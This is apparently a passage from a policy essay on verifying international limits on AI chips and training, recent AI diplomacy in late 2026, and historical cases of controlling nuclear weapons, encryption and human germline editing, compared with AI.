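An inspector would have to find the chips, make sure that none had disappeared, and find out what they were being used for. Governments can already do the first two to some extent, but they can barely do the third.

| Method | What it could reveal | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity data | Where the large data centres are | In use |
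| Reports on chip shipments | Who received which chips, and where | American law requires them for some exports; no worldwide register exists |
| Data centres' checks on customers | Who is renting the chips | American exporters must obtain records of them |
| Location checks on chips | Whether a chip is where its owner claims | Software exists; use in a treaty is a proposal |
| International inspection of data centres | Which chips are there and what the operator's records contain | Proposal |
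| Training records kept by the chips | Whether a run exceeded a limit | Proposal |

Satellites are good at finding big sites, but 16 H100 chips draw only about 20 kilowatts and fit in an ordinary room, so neither a satellite nor an electricity company would notice them. To find them, inspectors would need a register that tracks each chip from manufacture to destruction. The monthly reports under the new American rule are a small start, since they list the product, the quantity and the parties. Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

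Hendrycks and his co-authors want chips to help prove their location. A trusted computer could send a chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a computer in Singapore gets a reply within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A reply from a chip in Beijing would take about 30 milliseconds even if the signal travelled in a straight line at the speed of light. Nvidia had built optional location software by December 2025. A treaty would need a compulsory version that owners could not disable, and a way to stop them from copying the secret key that identifies each chip.

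Knowing where chips are does not show what they are used for. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model weights they are working on. The developer would give inspectors a record of how it trained the model, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched. They could check a random sample of chips. If a country used a tenth of its chips for forbidden training, a sample of 30 would include none of those chips only about 4 per cent of the time. If it used 1 per cent, inspectors would need a sample of about 300 to do as well.

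No country has tried this under a treaty. Companies would worry about their secrets, and armed forces are unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors. Chips made before the agreement would lack the necessary features, so inspectors would have to monitor them another way or have owners replace them. Governments could begin with satellites, registers and visits, and would probably detect a large project that way, but they could not yet be confident of detecting a small one.

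### What governments have agreed

On 9 November 2026, six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to BetaKit, the governments were France, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The signatories promised common methods for testing models, early warnings of serious incidents and confidential channels for whistleblowers. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers promised to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and to have ways of shutting those models down.

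The United States did not sign, although Bessent took part in the meeting, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The call sets no limit on what anyone may build and does not make clear who would enforce it. It could still make tests and incident reports easier to compare across countries.

The United States has put more effort into agreements about AI supply chains. A week later, it and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting them. They promised to work together against theft and smuggling, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Such cooperation makes chip controls harder to evade. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed groups of this kind.

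The United States and China have agreed to very little in writing about AI. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in September, both governments published statements announcing a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI that would meet in November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to report. By mid-November the channel was not yet working, and senior officials were still contacting each other directly, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites.

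Bessent had higher hopes for the dialogue. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A shared test could eventually help both governments recognise a dangerous model, but each might also learn something useful about the other's abilities.

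Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. The account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. It did not mention chips, even though the new American rule had taken effect that day. The White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared.

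The boldest claims came from American officials speaking after the trip. According to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but no one gave details or a date. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the unwritten understanding on military decisions.

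Trump had said in September that America was "not going to be putting on brakes", so his promise of guardrails is a change of tone. The promise may have no effect, or it may cover only accidents and terrorism, on which the two governments can agree without slowing AI development. To limit the development of superintelligence, they would have to agree on what to measure and let each other check it. The two presidents were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

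## Did control of earlier technologies extend to what came after them?

People often appeal to history when they discuss controlling AI, and they reach opposite conclusions depending on which technology they choose. Nuclear weapons, encryption and the genetic editing of human embryos are useful cases because in each one a state or a profession restrained an early form, and a stronger or easier form then appeared. These cases show how control carried over or broke down, but not how often either happens. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, warn that even the well-documented nuclear case is a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome.

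### Nuclear weapons

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the US government about as much control over a technology as any democracy has taken in peacetime. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which owned all the enriched uranium and plutonium in the country that could sustain a chain reaction, and every plant that could produce enough of it for a bomb within a reasonable time. Uranium miners needed a licence to sell their ore. All data on making atomic weapons was "restricted data" unless the commission decided it was safe to publish, and anyone who passed on such data to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

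The Act covered the hydrogen bomb from the start, even though Congress passed it six years before anyone tested one. Its ban on private weapons applied to any military device that used atomic energy, and the commission could add new substances to the list of fissionable materials. Control also carried over because a hydrogen bomb, which gets most of its power from fusing light atoms, needs a fission bomb to start the process. Anyone who could not get plutonium or enriched uranium for a fission bomb therefore could not build a hydrogen bomb.

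The government also had a real choice about whether to build the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 the commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme. President Truman ordered the work to continue in January 1950, and the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb on 1 November 1952. It was about 700 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

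The US government owned everything involved in developing the hydrogen bomb, but its physicists still misjudged what the weapon would do. In March 1954, the Castle Bravo test released about two and a half times the energy its designers expected, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would add almost nothing to the yield. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

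The United States failed to extend its control of nuclear technology abroad. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative on a new United Nations commission, proposed an international authority that would run or inspect all dangerous nuclear work. It would punish violators, and no great power could veto this. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first. The talks had failed by the end of the year. Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes would each have been enough to make them fail, including mutual distrust and conflicting interests around the world. The US government had largely given up hope of an agreement by the middle of 1946.

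Other states then built both kinds of weapon.

| Country | First fission test | First two-stage hydrogen bomb test | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2.7 |

The American lead over the Soviet Union was about four years for the fission bomb and three for the hydrogen bomb, so being first with one generation did not widen the lead in the next. Spies helped the Soviet Union build its first bomb. Britain had been a partner in the wartime project, but the 1946 Act stopped the United States from sharing even industrial information with other countries, and Britain built its own weapons anyway. American restraint probably would not have prevented the Soviet hydrogen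 bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, later wrote that Stalin would have seen such restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

Inspections and scarce material did more to limit the number of nuclear states later. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* describes the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, as much weaker than the body Baruch proposed. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, gave the agency more to do, because members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to inspections. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might be nuclear powers by the 1970s, but the usual count today is nine.

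Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because bomb material is hard to make. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that a country could build a bomb with 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent of this isotope, so a country has to process at least 3.5 tonnes of it, in a plant that is expensive and difficult to hide. Secrecy about how bombs work has mattered less. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. No private group has built a hydrogen bomb since.

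Inspection has failed too. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside the sites it declared. In 1992 they found signs that North Korea had understated its plutonium production, but governments did not manage to stop it from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and testing a bomb in 2006.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century, governments had the advanced methods nearly to themselves. This changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to communicate securely without first sharing a secret key.

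A cipher's strength depends partly on the length of its key, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A computer that tried a million keys a second would take about 13 days to try every 40-bit key, but almost 2,300 years to try every 56-bit key. So a programmer could often make a weak product strong by lengthening the key, which didn't require building a factory.

The US government classed strong encryption as a munition until 1996. It generally refused export licences for software with keys longer than 40 bits, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015). Americans could legally use strong encryption within the United States, but *A Milestone in Encryption Control* (Jarvis and Martin) explains that many companies sold the weak version of a product everywhere to avoid making two.

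In April 1993 the White House announced a voluntary programme based on a microchip called Clipper. The chip would encrypt telephone calls with a strong cipher, while federal agencies would keep a copy of each chip's key and release it to investigators who had a court order. A year later the computer scientist Matt Blaze found that users could forge the data the chip sent to identify its key, which let them use the strong encryption while preventing the government from decrypting their calls. Officials gave up on the chip but spent several more years trying to persuade companies to store spare keys themselves.

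The export rules were difficult to apply to code. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, noticed that the government allowed the export of hash functions, which can be used to check whether data have changed but do not hide them. He wrote a short program, Snuffle, that turned a hash function into a cipher. Phil Karn, an engineer, learned that he could export a book containing the source code of several ciphers but not a disk of the same code. Bernstein sued, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the US Constitution, though a different judge dismissed Karn's case.

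Phil Zimmermann released his free encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), in 1991, and because copying it cost nothing, it soon spread around the world. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the matter. However, PGP was so awkward to use that few people did. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told Jarvis and Martin that the agency would gladly have let amateurs write encryption software if it were guaranteed that no company earning more than $10 million a year would do so. The agency expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit.

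Large companies wanted encryption most, because customers would not shop or bank online without it. In 1993 an industry group counted 143 foreign encryption products on the market and 133 American ones. By 1999 more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries made or sold such products. Microsoft and others argued that the controls would let these rivals take the market, and Jarvis and Martin conclude that this argument was decisive. They base this on interviews with only about a dozen people, and not all of them agreed. One former NSA official thought the court rulings were the main reason. Baker suspected that companies could have made key storage acceptable to foreign customers, and that nobody looked closely at their claim that they couldn't.

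The government relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In 1996 it allowed exports of 56-bit encryption by companies that promised to develop a way of recovering keys, and in 1998 it dropped that condition. In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* let companies sell encryption of any key length to private customers in most countries after a technical review. Programmers could also post open-source code online for anyone to download, as long as they told the bureau where it was.

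Control had worked for a time, and the government had delayed the successor by several years. Bernstein writes on the cr.yp.to blog (2024) that in the late 1990s the rules still limited 95 per cent of secure web connections to 512-bit RSA keys. RSA is a different kind of cipher that needs much longer keys, and researchers publicly broke a 512-bit key in 1999. The policy also left a security hole that outlived it, lasting another fifteen years. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick a browser into using them.

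### Human germline editing

A germline edit changes the DNA of an egg, a sperm cell or an early embryo, and the resulting child can pass the change on. The restraint on such edits grew out of a February 1975 meeting about recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists have joined together from different organisms. About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California. Some had already paused their own experiments because they feared creating dangerous microbes. The participants agreed to resume most of the work with safety measures that matched the risk, and to put off the most dangerous experiments. They deliberately left the engineering of human beings off the agenda.

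The meeting mattered for later techniques because it led to a permanent institution. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, turned the recommendations into rules for the laboratories it funded, and an NIH committee reviewed proposals. When doctors proposed trying gene therapy on patients in the 1980s, the same committee reviewed those proposals too. In 1985 it announced that it would not consider any that would alter the germline.

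CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, arrived in 2012. Existing restrictions applied to it because they covered heritable changes, whatever the technique. In Europe, a 1997 convention forbids its members to permit treatment intended to change the genes of a patient's descendants. In the United States, Congress has since 2015 barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials of heritable edits. A trial cannot legally start without the agency, so this works as a ban, although Congress has to renew it every year. Also in 2015, an international summit of scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to go ahead with such edits before the method was safe and society broadly agreed.

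In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, which doctors can prevent in other ways. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. Since 2003, Chinese guidelines had forbidden implanting edited embryos, but they set no serious penalty. A court found that He's team had forged the ethical approval and sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime.

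The case shows how little a small team needs to break a norm. He Jiankui used ordinary fertility treatment and a tool that thousands of laboratories have. A journalist, not an inspector, found the trial documents shortly before He presented his work, when the twins were already several weeks old. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans but not alerted the public.

Yet the three births from He Jiankui's experiment are still the only publicly confirmed births of babies from edited embryos, which suggests that funding rules, law and the fear of disgrace deter nearly everyone. Restraint has also been easy so far because few people need editing. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have doctors test their embryos and choose a healthy one. The norm will be harder to maintain if companies find a market for heritable edits, and by 2025 American start-ups were raising money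 for research on them.

### Comparing the cases with AI

Five features help explain why the outcomes differed. The table separates the training of frontier models from models whose weights are already public because the two differ so much.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Encryption | Germline editing | Training frontier AI | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Enriched uranium, plutonium | None | Embryos and clinical skill, available in many places | Tens of thousands of advanced chips | A few dozen chips or fewer |
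| Visibility | Large plants, explosions | Almost none | Low until somebody talks | Sites visible, their use hidden | Almost none |
| Commercial demand | High for energy, none for bombs | Very high | Low so far | Very high | High |
| Ease of copying | Designs easy, material hard | Free | Method easy, each embryo needs treatment | Hard to repeat, easier to imitate | Free |
| Agreement among experts | Wide on the danger, not on the remedy | Mostly against control | Wide, against going ahead for now | Little | Little |

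Vermeer (2024) draws a similar distinction in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND Corporation study. The study suggests that international control modeled on nuclear governance may suit AI that could do serious harm, takes substantial resources and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but widely accessible, it suggests drawing on the governance of genetic engineering, and it advises caution about copying how governments handled encryption.

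Frontier AI training resembles the nuclear case mainly in its need for scarce equipment, and that resemblance may not last. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls tenfold every year. If the uranium needed for a bomb had fallen at that rate, the minimum would have dropped from 3.5 tonnes to 3.5 kilograms in three years, too fast for any inspectorate to keep up.

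Nuclear technology and AI also differ in commercial demand. Congress could make the state the sole owner of fissile material in 1946 because there was hardly any industry to object. Zaidi and Dafoe note that states paid for early nuclear work, whereas private companies develop most AI and would probably continue whatever governments did. They also point out that a nuclear power gains little from more weapons once it can reliably retaliate, while there is no obvious point at which further advances in AI stop being useful. That makes a lasting agreement harder, since each side would always gain by going further.

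Released weights are similar to encryption software, and a government would probably be no better at recalling them than it was at recalling PGP. It could still deter respectable firms from using them, much as the encryption rules kept strong products out of ordinary shops.

The germline rules still applied after the technique changed completely because they named an outcome. American rules based on encryption key length needed revision every year or two, and compute thresholds already have the same problem. But most of the profession also supported the germline rules, and AI researchers have no comparable agreement, even on whether anyone should build a superintelligence.

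### Who designed the successor

People designed the later forms of nuclear weapons, encryption and gene editing. A fission bomb sets off a hydrogen bomb, but Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out how to make it do so. Programmers, not PGP itself, improved PGP's code. A child with an edited gene may pass it on, but people would have to plan any further edit.

Governments could therefore influence the successor technology through the people who worked on it. The 1946 Act required the FBI to investigate anyone who would see restricted data, and in 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. The NIH could refuse biologists grants, and colleagues could ruin their reputations. Scientists could also choose to hold back, as those who met at Asilomar had done.

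AI models already do part of the research that produces the next models. The more of it they do, the less a state can achieve by vetting, paying or shaming researchers, because a model does not need funding or a reputation. Controls on chips and electricity would still work, since a model needs both. But AI systems are already helping to find ways to train their successors with less compute, whereas a fission bomb could not help anyone build the next one with less plutonium.
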